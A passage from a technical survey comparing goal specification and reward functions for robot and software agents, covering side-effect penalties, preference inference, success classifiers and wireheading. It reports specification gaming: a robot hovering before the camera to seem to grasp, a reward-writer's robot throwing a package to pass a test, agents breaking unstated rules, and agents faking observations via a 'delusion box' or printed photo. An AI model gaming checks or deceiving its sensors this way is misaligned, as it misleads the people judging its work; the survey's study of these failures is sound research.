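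Another post, *AGI is likely to be cautious*, disputes Russell's claim, arguing that extreme values are likely only in a perfectly known environment. Uncertainty can make a drastic plan look risky, but in the widget example the drastic plan is the one that removes the uncertainty.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that the problem disappears if the robot can hold every unmentioned attribute constant. With a suitably chosen objective, any increase in the robot's score then benefits the person too. But it is hard to get a robot to leave alone the many things nobody has listed.

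### Penalising what the agent can't undo

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, approach this by penalising the loss of options. Their agent receives the task reward minus a penalty,

$$r(s_t,a_t) - \beta\, d(s_{t+1}; s'_{t+1}),$$

where $s'$ is a baseline state for comparison, such as the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing. The number $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty.

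To measure $d$, they first define $R(x,y)$, which is how reachable a state $y$ is from a state $x$. This is the expected value of $\gamma_r^{N}$ under the best policy for getting there, where $N$ is the number of steps it takes and $\gamma_r$ is at most 1. In a world without randomness it equals $\gamma_r^{\,d^\star(x,y)}$, so it is another way of expressing temporal distance. In a world with $n$ states $x_1, \dots, x_n$, relative reachability is the average loss of reachability compared with the baseline:

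$$d(s; s') = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max\{0,\; R(s', x_i) - R(s, x_i)\}.$$

Suppose the arm can be in five positions and the cup can be whole or broken, which makes ten states. While the cup is whole, the arm can reach all ten. After the cup breaks, the arm can reach only the five states with a broken cup. With $\gamma_r = 1$, the average loss is 0.5, so if $\beta$ is 10, the penalty for breaking the cup is 5 points.

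Now suppose the task is worth 50 points and each step subtracts 1. The direct route takes 4 steps and breaks the cup, for a total of 41. The route around the cup takes 6 steps and totals 44, so the agent goes around even though no one mentioned the cup.

A flat ban on irreversible actions would also have protected the cup, but it would stop a robot from making an omelette, because that requires breaking eggs. With the penalty, losing 5 points for breaking an egg doesn't deter the robot from making a 50-point omelette. If $\beta$ were 200, it would lose 100 points for the egg and wouldn't cook. In their experiments, Krakovna and colleagues chose $\beta$ separately for each task and penalty by checking the agent's behaviour against the designer's true preferences, but a designer facing unknown side effects couldn't make that check.

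The choice of baseline can also create new problems. In one of the paper's small grid worlds, a sushi restaurant, a dish moves along a conveyor belt towards a hungry customer. When the baseline was the starting state, the agent took the dish off the belt, because eating it would have been an irreversible change.

In another grid world, the agent earned its reward by taking a vase off a belt before the vase fell and broke. With the do-nothing baseline, some versions of the agent collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt, because the vase would have broken if the agent had never acted. Krakovna and colleagues avoided both results by comparing each state with what would have happened if the agent had skipped only its latest action, and including that action's delayed effects.

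This version also has a known failure in the case of a car on a winding road, where skipping an action means crashing. The crash would spill the coffee anyway, so the agent receives no penalty for spilling it. The exact measure is also impractical beyond grid worlds, since it requires computing how reachable every state is from every other. Krakovna and colleagues suggest using a smaller set of representative states and learning policies to reach them. A goal-conditioned agent already learns similar policies, but if the cup is never in its camera's view, its latent states don't distinguish a whole cup from a broken one, and the penalty for breaking it is zero.

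### Learning from the room as it was found

Relative reachability treats every lost option alike, whether or not anybody wanted it. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, look in the scene for evidence of what people want. By the time a robot arrives in a room, the people living there have arranged it largely to their liking. If a fragile vase in a busy room is still whole, people have probably been avoiding it.

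For example, suppose somebody has reached across the table 20 times, passing close to the cup. A careless person would knock it over on 10% of reaches and a careful person on 1%. The cup would survive all 20 reaches with a probability of 12% if the person is careless and 82% if they are careful. If the robot initially considers the two equally likely, finding the cup intact should raise its belief that the person is careful from 50% to 87%.

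The algorithm of Shah and colleagues, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past, does this for any reward that is a weighted sum of features. It searches for the weights $\theta$ that make the observed state $s_0$ most probable, adding up all the histories that could have led there:

$$p(s_0 \mid \theta) = \sum_{\text{histories ending in } s_0} p(\text{history} \mid \theta).$$

The robot then maximises a combination of this inferred reward and the one the user specified. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) gives another example of such evidence. If the robot could reach the goal by crossing a carpet that nobody has ever walked on, it can infer that it should take the paved path instead.

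Shah and colleagues compared their algorithm with relative reachability in simple grid worlds.

| Test | Relative reachability | Simulating the past |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid a vase on the way to a door | Passed | Passed |
| Avoid a moving toy train as well | Passed | Passed |
| Harvest apples, with only a part-filled basket as a clue | Failed | Passed |
| Use up a battery to keep a train running, unasked | Failed | Passed |
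| Avoid a vase that lay far from the person's route | Passed | Failed |

The battery test shows the advantage of inferring preferences. Using a battery is irreversible, so relative reachability discourages it. But one missing battery and a running train are evidence that the person wanted the train to run.

The last test shows the main weakness. An object that stands where nobody ever reaches survives however careless people are, so we can't tell from finding it intact whether they care about it. In the test, the vase was out of the person's way, and the robot broke it. The robot avoided the vase when the researchers no longer told the algorithm where the person had started, because some of the possible starting points put the vase in the person's way. Shah and colleagues give a larger example. People want oxygen in the atmosphere, but they didn't put it there, so the algorithm wouldn't infer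 that they want it.

Krakovna and colleagues expected this approach to interfere with ordinary change, because it takes the starting state as its standard. It didn't in the toy train example, where the algorithm gave no weight to the train's starting position because that position was no evidence of what the person wanted. But inferred preferences can conflict with the request. Shah and colleagues warn that a robot might carry out a task it inferred instead of the one it was given.

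The algorithm also needs hand-coded features and a known model of how the environment works. A learned world model might replace the known one, but the researchers tested the algorithm only in worlds small enough to list every state.

### Many pictures instead of one

The incidental details are easier to deal with, because the user can vary them. Suppose the user takes ten photographs with the red block in the tray, and moves the arm, the blue block and the lamp between shots. A simple rule would then divide each squared error by how much that variable varied across the examples:

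$$C = \sum_i \frac{(x_i - \mu_i)^2}{\sigma_i^2}.$$

Suppose the block's position varied by 2 cm and the arm's by 20 cm. A plan that puts the arm at its average position but leaves the block 10 cm from its average position has a cost of 25. A plan that puts the block in the right place but leaves the arm 20 cm away has a cost of 1, so the agent chooses it. With a single photograph and equal weights, the costs would be 100 and 400, and the agent would choose the first plan, which leaves the block outside the tray.

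If the user doesn't think to move the lamp between photographs, though, the agent will treat the lamp's position as essential. The agent could also still disturb a cup outside the frame, however many photographs of the table the user provides.

A success classifier uses the examples more flexibly. It is a network trained to tell images of success from images of failure, and the agent uses its output as a reward. The classifier can learn that the block may lie in any corner of the tray, which the formula above handles badly. But the agent searches for whatever image gets the highest output, including images unlike any in the classifier's training data. The agent might hold something red close to the lens, or block the camera's view of the tray.

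People can be fooled in a similar way. *Specification gaming*, the article that popularized the upside-down Lego brick example, also describes a simulated robot trained on human judgments to grasp an object. The robot instead hovered between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping the object.

A common defence is to keep retraining the classifier with the agent's own images as examples of failure. If each batch contains equal numbers of example images and agent images, the ideal classifier's output is

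$$D(s) = \frac{p_{\text{examples}}(s)}{p_{\text{examples}}(s) + p_{\text{agent}}(s)}.$$

Suppose a trick image makes up 30% of the agent's images and none of the examples of success. The classifier's output for it falls to 0, so the agent no longer gets a reward for the trick. If images of one kind of real success make up 20% of both sets, the classifier outputs 0.5 for them, even though half of them were labelled as failures in training. This defence works only against tricks that the agent has already tried and that look different from success on camera.

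### Asking in words

An instruction leaves out many incidental details. "Put the red block in the tray" doesn't specify the arm's final position or the lighting. But to plan with an instruction, an agent needs a way to compare a sentence with a predicted future.

*Grounded World Model* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) builds its world model inside a network that can already compare videos with text. The network was trained to find videos that match a written description. Its encoder $E$ turns video into a detailed latent state, and its readout $B$ turns either that state or a text into a single vector. Matching videos and texts get vectors that point in similar directions. The researchers leave both $E$ and $B$ unchanged.

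They then train only a predictor $P$. Its input is the current camera image, followed by drawings of the robot alone in the positions that a candidate plan would put it in. From these, $P$ predicts the latent state of the whole future video, including what happens to the objects. Training requires recordings of robots and their actions, but no written descriptions. For a candidate plan $a$ and an instruction $\ell$, the planning cost is

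$$C(a) = -\cos\Big(B\big(P(E(o_t, R(a)))\big),\; B\big(\ell, E(o_t)\big)\Big),$$

where $o_t$ is the current image and $R(a)$ the set of drawings.

Li and colleagues' main test, WISER, has 288 simulated tasks. In each one, a robot has to pick up the right cube and put it on the right printed picture. Identifying the cube or picture from the instruction may require general knowledge about things such as animals or landmarks. The images and instructions were new, but the robot had seen the movements in training. Li and colleagues compared their planner with ten vision-language-action models, which turn images and instructions directly into movements and which they had trained on the same demonstrations.

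| Method | Training tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded World Model | 92% | 87% |
| Ten vision-language-action models, average | 90% | 22% |

The best of the ten models reached 47% on the new tasks. These models still moved competently, but they chose the wrong cube or the wrong destination. Li and colleagues' planner had an easier job in one respect, since it only had to choose among 12 recorded movements, and a random choice would have succeeded about 8% of the time. Its score also depended on a program that split each instruction into picking up and putting down. When the planner received the whole instruction, its success rate fell to 73%. The best competing model did worse with split instructions, so the comparison used whole instructions for that model and split ones for the planner.

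In a more realistic simulation, the researchers gave V-JEPA 2-AC, Meta's planner for robot arms, a goal image and the same candidate movements. It completed 25 of 70 trials, and in all 45 failures it chose the wrong object or destination. The Grounded World Model completed all 70 from an instruction. The two systems also differ in other ways, so the gap doesn't measure only the benefit of using an instruction instead of an image. On a real arm, Li and colleagues' planner succeeded in 55 of 60 trials. In two of the five failures, it chose an object close to the right one.

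A world model can use language for actions but images for goals. In *LaLa-World* (Song, Gu and colleagues, 2026), the actions are phrases such as "move slightly left", and the goal is an image. The planner minimises the squared distance to that image's whole latent state, so the arm's pose and the lighting are also part of the goal.

### Which cheese does the mouse want?

Vague wording leaves out incidental details, but it can also leave out details that matter. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, describe a mouse that heads for a piece of cheese in a maze. The mouse might want that particular piece or any cheese, and it might want to eat the cheese now or secure it for later. It might only want to stop being hungry.

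If a goal is a set of conditions $\{p_1, \dots, p_n\}$, it is hard to tell whether an agent is pursuing that goal or a more specific one with an extra condition $p_{n+1}$. This is called the problem of granularity. A tennis player who wins in under an hour may have wanted to win that quickly, or just to win. It is also hard to tell whether the agent would accept a similar condition, such as cream cheese in place of another food.

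Rajcic and Søgaard consider how to work out an agent's goal from its behaviour. A robot that receives an instruction has the reverse problem, because it must work out what behaviour would satisfy the instruction. "Put the red block in the tray" leaves open whether another red block would do, and whether the block may lean on the rim. A photograph settles both questions, but it also specifies details that the user doesn't care about.

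People often don't name the object they want. In *IntentionNav*, Qian, Li and colleagues (2026) tested agents in simulated homes with 500 indirect requests, such as "the room feels stuffy". The agents, which used three vision-language models, identified the right kind of object in 48.3% of episodes. They ended within 2 metres of it in 24.9%, and within 1 metre with the object in view in only 5.5%. Misunderstanding explains only part of this, because the agents came within 2 metres at some point in 68.7% of episodes but often didn't stop there.

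### What happens when nobody states the rules

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-Bench*, measured the effect of leaving out parts of an instruction. They tested software agents, not robots, on 48 command-line tasks such as setting directory permissions or transcribing audio. Each task had one complete version and six in which the goal, the context or the constraints were ambiguous or missing. The context includes details such as which file to use, and the constraints include which data the agent must not open. They ran five language models, each with four agent programs, for a total of 20,160 runs. A run counted as successful if the agent finished the intended task and obeyed every intended constraint.

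| Instruction | Finished the task | Obeyed the constraints | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Ambiguous goal | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% |
| Missing goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Ambiguous context | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% |
| Missing context | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Ambiguous constraints | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| Missing constraints | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

The agents usually failed to finish when the goal was unclear, and a user would notice that. When the constraints were left out, they finished slightly more often than with complete instructions, but every finished run broke a rule. A user who checked only the final result would see nothing wrong, just as a photograph of the tray wouldn't show the broken cup.

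The 0% result shows that these agents seldom kept within the intended limits by default. It shouldn't be read as a rate of everyday harm, because Huang and colleagues deliberately included tools that could break the rules. An agent also can't be expected to guess every unstated rule.

The agent programs could have asked for the missing information, but three of the four did so in only about 9% to 11% of runs with incomplete instructions, and the fourth in 27%. Nobody answered these requests during the tests, so the researchers estimated the benefit of a full answer from the same system's results with complete instructions. Success would have risen from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal was missing, but only from 0% to 3.2% when the constraints were missing. An agent that hasn't been told a rule still has a task it can finish, so it has less reason to ask than an agent with no goal, which can tell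 that something is missing.

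## When is giving a goal better than writing a reward function?

Users who give goals and designers who write reward functions can both forget a constraint, but writing a reward function takes much more skill than taking a photograph of the goal. The extra work may be worthwhile for a robot that will do one job for years, but it is harder to justify for one that gets a new job every day. Few researchers have given an agent the same task in both forms, so most of the evidence is about one form or the other.

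### Thirty people and a hungry agent

Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 reinforcement-learning practitioners for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* and found that 92% had designed their latest reward function by trial and error. They then studied the consequences of this practice on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent should spend as many of its 200 steps as possible without hunger. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. A reward function for this task had only four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

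Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 such reward functions and ranked the functions by how long the agents stayed fed during training. Changing the discount factor or the learning rate reshuffled the ranking almost completely, with rank correlations between 0.04 and 0.12 (1 means the same order and 0 means no relation). With one reward function, the agent stayed fed for about 94,000 steps of training at a discount factor of 0.8, but only about 12,600 at 0.99. Switching between learning algorithms had a similar effect on 107 reward functions written by people. Booth and colleagues call this overfitting, meaning that a reward function that works well may suit only the algorithm and settings its designer happened to use.

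They also gave 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, most of them students, an hour to choose a reward function, an algorithm and its settings. Every available algorithm could learn from the obvious reward of 1 for each step on which the agent was fed, but 97% of the participants added hints about how to behave. Of the submitted reward functions, 83% described the task correctly when the food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 47% did when they were in opposite corners. Of the 22 participants who tried several reward functions and submitted one that worked in the easier layout, 15 had rejected another that did much better with at least one standard algorithm.

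Most participants had judged how good each situation was, without adding up what the agent would earn over time. One participant gave 1 point for being fed and not thirsty, −1 for being hungry and thirsty, and 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty. An agent that maximises its total points will stay at the water and drink forever. The lifting bonus in the tray example failed in the same way.

A user who gives a goal doesn't assign any points, so they can't make this mistake, but the agent's builder can still make a similar one. Singh's learned planning cost worked far better with one set of world-model weights than with another, so how well a distance measure works can also depend heavily on the world model it is paired with.

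### A crash or a parked car

Reward functions for self-driving cars have to weigh many things against each other, which makes them harder to design. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, reviewed 19 publications and judged that 13 rewarded ways of driving, such as staying near the centre of the lane, as well as outcomes. For nine reward functions, they could compare the total reward for a trip that ends in a crash halfway with the total for a car that stays parked. Seven gave the crash the higher total.

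They then calculated how much risk each reward function accepts. Let $G$ be the total reward for a trip and $p$ the probability of arriving safely. Driving and staying parked are equally good when

$$G(\text{parked}) = p\,G(\text{arrive}) + (1-p)\,G(\text{crash}).$$

Suppose arriving earns 100, staying parked earns 0 and crashing earns −900. Then $p$ is 0.9, so driving is worth as much as staying parked if the car crashes once for every nine safe arrivals. If each trip is 10 km long, that is one crash every 95 km. To raise that distance to 100,000 km, the designer would have to set the crash penalty at almost a million. Even for the strictest of the nine reward functions, the break-even crash rate was about 2,000 times the rate that Knox and colleagues roughly estimated for drunk drivers aged 16 or 17.

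One of the nine came from a racing game, where crashes injure no one. Designers may also keep the penalty low on purpose, because an unskilled agent that is penalized heavily for crashing can learn never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest fixing the true penalty at the right level, but starting training with a smaller one and raising it as the agent improves.

A bare goal does even worse on this test. Under it, a crash has the same value as staying at home, so $p$ is 0 and any chance of arriving justifies the trip.

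The test also shows an advantage of reward functions that people can read. Knox and colleagues found these faults with arithmetic, before training any agent. A learned distance between images can have a fault just as large, but finding it takes an experiment like Sakib and colleagues' test of how much a robot's hand affects the distance.

### Language models that write the reward

If writing reward functions is slow and error-prone, a language model can do some of the work. The best-known system is Eureka, which Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Eureka*. It gives GPT-4 the simulator's source code and a description of the task, then searches for a good reward function:

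1. The model writes 16 reward functions as computer code.
2. A standard algorithm trains an agent on each one that runs.
3. A test of success scores the trained agents.
4. The model receives the best reward function, with a summary of how each of its terms changed during training, and writes 16 new versions.

Each search has five rounds, or up to 80 training runs, and Ma and colleagues ran five searches for each task. They report that Eureka outperformed expert-written reward functions on 83% of 29 simulated tasks, with an average improvement of 52% on a normalised scale. The 83% seems to include ties, since it matches the 24 tasks on which they describe Eureka as equal to or better than the experts. Eureka also helped a simulated hand learn to spin a pen, after an extra stage of training on simpler movements. Without the summary of the separate terms, the average score on one group of tasks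 fell by 28.6%.

Eureka automates reward shaping but, like hindsight relabelling, still needs a person to provide a test of success. It also needs the simulator to expose quantities such as the positions of objects, whereas a goal given as a photograph requires neither the test nor these quantities.

A success test can also miss bad behaviour. In *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) asked for a humanoid robot that walks to a package, stands behind it and pushes it gently to a target. Eureka's reward function produced a robot that threw the package, which passed the success test because the package reached the target. Using a photograph of the package at its target as the goal would not have ruled out the throw either.

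Their own system, RDA, has a model watch videos of the trained robot, score each stage of the task and describe what went wrong before it revises the code. With RDA, the robot pushed the package as asked. Both systems used GPT-5 and the same computing budget, so the throw came from Eureka's lack of visual feedback, not from a weaker language model. On 12 tabletop tasks, RDA succeeded 90% of the time and scored 0.95 out of 1 for following instructions. On four humanoid tasks, it succeeded about as often as Eureka and followed the instructions better. Another language model, GPT-4.1, gave the instruction-following scores, so they depend on its judgement.

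Other successors try to search more efficiently. *RF-Agent* (2026) arranges candidate reward functions in a tree and develops the promising branches. *MLREF* (2026) compares its method with Eureka and RF-Agent, which each get 80 training runs per task. The system in *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (2026) divides a task into short subtasks, because reward functions for whole tasks tend to be complicated. *Act-Observe-Rewrite* (2026) does not use reinforcement learning. Instead, its model rewrites the robot's control code after each attempt. This takes far fewer resources, but its best performance is lower on tasks that benefit from long training.

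Systems that write reward functions automatically save human time by using computing time, and they need more of it for each new task. They strengthen the case for using a reward function instead of a goal most when someone has a good simulator and one important task. That person can now get an expert-level reward function without an expert, but still needs to watch the result.

### A goal image against the true reward

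LEXA, the agent with an explorer and an achiever, provides a rare direct comparison of the two approaches. Mendonca and colleagues took seven standard control tasks with reward functions and made a matching goal image for each. LEXA trained without the reward and received the goal image only at the end. The table compares the reward it then collected with the reward collected by two other agents, DrQ-v2 and Plan2Explore. DrQ-v2 received the true reward throughout training, while Plan2Explore received it only after exploring.

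| Task | LEXA, goal image | Plan2Explore, reward given later | DrQ-v2, reward throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker: stand | 957 | 331 | 968 |
| Hopper: stand | 840 | 841 | 957 |
| Balance a pole | 886 | 950 | 989 |
| Balance a pole, success-only reward | 996 | 860 | 983 |
| Swing up a pendulum | 788 | 792 | 837 |
| Catch a ball in a cup | 969 | 962 | 909 |
| Reach a small target | 937 | 66 | 970 |

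LEXA averaged 96% of DrQ-v2's return and beat it on two tasks. It was furthest behind on the one-legged hopper, where it reached 88%. It also beat Plan2Explore on four of the seven tasks, although Plan2Explore had the actual reward function.

These tasks suit a goal image unusually well. In each one, the agent must reach a situation and stay there, so a single picture contains nearly everything the reward function measures. A picture of a cheetah in mid-stride, by contrast, can't specify that it should run as fast as possible. The numbers for LEXA also come from a single training run per task, with early stopping, and Mendonca and colleagues warn against using them for rigorous comparisons. Still, the results show that an agent can do nearly as well without ever seeing the reward if the task is to hold a pose or a position.

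Handling objects is harder. LEXA failed in most of its attempts in the kitchen, where it had to learn what kettles, switches and doors do with no indication of which movements mattered. A designer with a single kitchen task could have rewarded the movements that mattered directly. But one LEXA agent attempted all the kitchen goals after two to five days of training on one graphics processor, while hand-written rewards would have required a separate function for each goal. Mendonca and colleagues did write tests of success, including kitchen thresholds that they set by eye, but they used these only to measure the agent's performance.

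Some tasks have a short, exact reward function but no useful picture of the goal. A program that plays Go can receive a point for winning, but a single picture can't represent that goal because a won game can end in many different positions. Dharna and colleagues recount how AlphaGo, trained partly by reinforcement learning, beat the champion Lee Sedol with moves that expert players had not considered. When a program can check success correctly and with little computation, a reward function is hard to improve on.

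### One hard goal from the first day

LEXA practises many goals because the user's goal isn't known in advance. Liu, Tang and Eysenbach (2024), in *A Single Goal is All You Need*, studied the opposite case, in which the agent is given one goal from the start. The agent tries to reach that goal in every training episode, with no reward function, easier practice goals, curiosity reward or world model.

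The method, contrastive learning, teaches the agent to tell which later situations really followed from an action. One network turns a state and an action into a list of numbers $\phi(s,a)$, and another turns a later state into a list $\psi(s_f)$. The product of the two lists serves as a score. Training raises the score of states that did follow and lowers the score of states from elsewhere in the data, by maximising

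$$\log \frac{e^{\phi(s,a)^\top \psi(s_f)}}{\sum_j e^{\phi(s,a)^\top \psi(s_j)}} ,$$

where $s_f$ is the true later state and the sum runs over it and the alternatives. If the true state scores 2 and three alternatives score 0, the fraction is 0.71. After training, a high score means that the action makes the later state much more likely than usual. The policy then learns to choose actions with a high $\phi(s,a)^\top \psi(g)$ for the goal $g$.

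Before the agent has ever reached the goal, this score is little better than a guess, so Liu and colleagues expected poor exploration. A policy that acted at random never succeeded in 600,000 episodes of any of the three robot tasks, or in 400,000 episodes of a spiral maze. The single-goal agent first succeeded after the following number of attempts, averaged over five training runs:

| Task | Attempts before first success |
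|---|---|
| Put a lid on a box | 3,197 |
| Move a block to another bin | 9,329 |
| Find the end of a spiral maze | 11,724 |
| Put a peg in a hole | 15,895 |

Long before these successes, the agent had learned to move its hand, then to push the object, and then to pick it up. It did considerably better than the same algorithm practising on easy, medium and hard goals that people had chosen.

It also did better than Soft Actor-Critic, a standard algorithm, trained with hand-written dense rewards, which give credit for partial progress. The Soft Actor-Critic agent collected more reward as training went on but rarely reached the goal. This doesn't show that dense rewards are worse in general, because the two agents used different algorithms. Earlier methods had solved these robot tasks with dense rewards, and Booth and colleagues' results suggest that performance can depend heavily on which reward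 is paired with which algorithm.

The goal also didn't specify how to do the task. In the block task, one training run produced a policy that pushed the block against the wall of its bin and flicked it into the other bin, while another run produced a policy that lifted the block and put it down gently. The difference would matter to a user with a fragile block.

### Why the agent explores

Liu and colleagues could not explain the exploration, but a later paper by some of the same researchers largely does. Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL*, prove that, if training matches each action with the average of its future states, the agent behaves as if it were maximising a reward of

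$$\psi(s)^\top \psi(g),$$

which measures how much a state resembles the goal in the learned representation. At the start, almost every state resembles the goal. When the agent passes through a region without finding the goal, training lowers the resemblance there, so unvisited regions become more attractive. Once it succeeds, training raises the resemblance along the successful route, and the agent starts to repeat that route. The explorer's reward in LEXA fades with familiarity too, but LEXA's designers had to build that in.

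The effect doesn't depend on neural networks. Bastankhah and colleagues reproduced it on the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with a table that held a short list of numbers for each state. When they replaced the lists with a separate similarity score for every pair of states, the agent needed about 100 times as much experience. The short lists force states to share information, which seems to drive the exploration.

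The hidden reward can also mislead the agent. In a maze with four rooms, the researchers gave one patch of floor the same representation as the goal. The agent often detoured to that patch, even on trips that ended at the real goal. Someone who supplied only a goal would have no reward code to check for the cause.

*Temporal Representations for Exploration* (2026) uses the same kind of learned similarity for agents that have no goal yet. Its method rewards the agent for visiting states from which the future is hard to recognise.

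### What does it cost not to know the task?

An agent that knows its one goal can ignore most of the world, but an agent that must be ready for anything can't. Jin, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2020) put a price on this in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*. Their agent first explores without a reward. It then receives any number of reward functions and has to find, for each one, a policy whose return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible, without collecting more data. For a world with $S$ states and $A$ actions, the number of episodes grows as follows, leaving out logarithms and factors that depend on the length of an episode:

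$$\text{known reward: } \frac{SA}{\varepsilon^2}, \qquad \text{unknown reward: } \frac{S^2A}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

With 100 states, four actions and an $\varepsilon$ of 0.1, the first expression is 40,000 and the second is 4 million. They also proved that no method can avoid the extra factor of $S$ in the worst case.

The factor arises because an agent that knows the reward only has to estimate the average value of what follows each action. An agent that doesn't know the reward has to learn the probability of each of the 100 next states, accurately enough for whatever values someone later assigns to them. If every task needed its own fresh data, exploring once for all tasks would start to need less data than exploring for each separately at about 100 tasks.

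A real robot should usually need less data than this. The bound covers every possible reward function, but in this example the goal is always one of 100 states. The bound also allows for worlds where an action might lead to any state, while a gripper's next position is always close to its current one. Still, the result supports Hu and colleagues' suggestion that such an agent may need some information about its future tasks. Existing recordings can also supply some of the data, and Sobal and colleagues' planner could apply what it learned from them to new mazes.

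### Goals with something added

A designer can combine the two approaches, using a goal to specify the outcome, a constraint to rule out what must not happen on the way, and a temporary hint to help the agent learn.

Bastankhah and colleagues tried the first combination in their maze. They gave every state in one room the negative of the goal's representation, $\psi(s) = -\psi(g)$. The agent avoided that room during and after training, and found another way to the goal. This is a preliminary result from a simple maze, and someone had to know which room to forbid. But for a warehouse robot that must keep out of a loading bay, marking the bay once is much easier than balancing a reward function, and the mark can apply to every goal.

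Hints are safest in the potential-based form, which leaves the best policy unchanged. The designer gives each state a potential $\Phi$ and adds

$$\gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$. In the tray example, let the potential be 0.25 while the block is in the air and 0 otherwise, with $\gamma$ at 0.98. Lifting the block earns 0.245. Each further step in the air costs 0.005, and putting the block down costs 0.25. The discounted total for holding the block up forever is exactly zero, so the arm gets a hint to lift the block and no reason to keep it there. Knox and colleagues recommend writing such hints separately from the true reward and reporting both totals, which none of the eight papers with shaped rewards that they studied closely had done.

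A goal can also be a condition that must be met before a more detailed score counts. In *Reward as an Agent for Embodied World Models*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) used learned judges of video quality as the reward for training world models that generate robot videos. The judges gave high scores to videos in which blur or shadow hid physical errors, and to videos in which hardly anything moved. The researchers' replacement gives 70% of the weight to completing the task, 20% to plausible physics and 10% to image quality. With a weighted sum alone, a video of a failed task could still score 0.3 for its physics and image quality, so their rule sets the score to zero if the evidence shows that the task failed.

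People and language models can also divide the job of writing the reward. When Ma and colleagues started Eureka from a human reward function on several hand-manipulation tasks, the resulting reward beat both the human's and the one Eureka wrote from scratch. They suggest that people know which quantities matter but are worse at combining them into a reward. If that is right, a person's time is better spent naming the things to reach and to avoid than choosing weights.

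### Choosing between them

| | Reward function | Goal image | The goal is the better choice if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human effort | A new function for each task, or a success test and many training runs | One distance measure for the agent, then one picture per task | you expect many tasks |
| Typical error | The agent earns points for something you didn't want | The picture omits a limit, or the distance misjudges progress | the end result matters most, and you can add any limits separately |
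| Data | Practice on one task | Broad exploration or varied recordings | broad data are cheap and safe to collect |
| Performance on one task | Best when a program can measure success exactly | Close for poses and positions, less reliable with objects | success looks like one recognisable scene |
| A new task | A new function and usually more training | A new picture | tasks change often |
| Checking | Calculate totals for good and bad examples before training | Test how the agent ranks good and bad outcomes | you can run those tests before a mistake is costly |

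## Does the goal refer to the world or only to the agent's picture of it?

A user who photographs the red block in the tray wants the block itself to be there, but the agent judges its success from its camera and its world model. If somebody taped a print of the goal photograph in front of the lens, the agent could judge that it had succeeded while the block was still on the table. An agent with an arm that can pick up a print could also put one in front of the lens itself.

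### Three places to define a goal

Let $s_t$ be the true state of the world, $o_t$ the camera image and $z_t$ the latent state. A goal can be a condition on any of them:

$$\text{observation goal: } o_t \approx o_g, \qquad \text{latent goal: } z_t \approx z_g, \qquad \text{world goal: } s_t \in G,$$

where $G$ contains every situation in which the block is in the tray.

| Situation | Observation goal | Latent goal | World goal |
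|---|---|---|---|
| Block in the tray, clear view | Met | Met | Met |
| Print in front of the lens, block on the table | Met | Met if the encoder uses only the current image | Not met |
| Block in the tray, lamp off | Not met | Met only if the encoder ignores the light | Met |

LeWorldModel encodes each image separately, so identical pixels always give identical latent states, and a latent goal offers no protection against the print. LEXA's latent state also depends on earlier images and actions, so it could differ between an arm that has just put down a block and one that has just picked up a print. But a single goal photograph has no history to compare with the arm's. FIRM-WM leaves its memory out of the planning cost for a similar reason.

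A planner can find this trick only if its world model predicts what the camera will show when the arm lifts the print. Recordings of ordinary block-pushing probably wouldn't teach the model to predict this, but broader training data might.

### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, studied a general version of the print. Their "delusion box" is a program that sits between the world and the agent's senses, and the agent can rewrite it at every step. The world produces an observation $o^e_t$, but the agent receives

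$$o_t = d_t(o^e_t),$$

where the agent chooses the function $d_t$ as part of its action. They asked which kinds of idealised agent, with unlimited computing power, would use the box.

One of them is a goal-seeking agent whose goal is a condition on its observations. Reaching the goal is worth half as much for every extra step it takes. Suppose the agent needs $\ell_a$ steps to reach the goal honestly and $\ell_o$ steps to show itself a sequence of observations that meets the goal. If $P$ is the probability it gives to the box existing, the box is worth at least $P \cdot 2^{-\ell_o}$ and the honest route $2^{-\ell_a}$. The agent therefore uses the box at the latest once

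$$P > 2^{\,\ell_o - \ell_a}.$$

If moving the block takes 12 steps and one false image is enough, the threshold is 1 in 2,048, or about 0.05%.

A reward-maximising agent would use the box too, but it only has to fake the reward and can keep receiving real images. A goal defined on observations is worse in this respect, because the agent has to replace the images themselves and can then no longer see the world.

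Of Ring and Orseau's four agents, only the knowledge-seeking one avoids using the box constantly, because it learns nothing about the world from observations it has written itself. Ring and Orseau present their results as arguments rather than full proofs. LEXA's explorer has a similar protection, since a print that its networks could all predict would earn it almost no reward, but LEXA's achiever does not.

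### Scoring the model instead of the camera

People often pursue goals about things they can't currently observe. In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2011) gives the example of his dogs, which he can't see but believes are resting in the kitchen. He judges their well-being from his mental model and has a reason to avoid anything that would make the model less accurate.

Hibbard proposes that an artificial agent do the same in two steps. The agent first uses its history $h$ of actions and observations to find the most probable model $q$ of its environment. It then computes utility from the model's hidden variables $z$:

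$$u(h) = \sum_z P(z \mid h, q)\; u_q(h,z).$$

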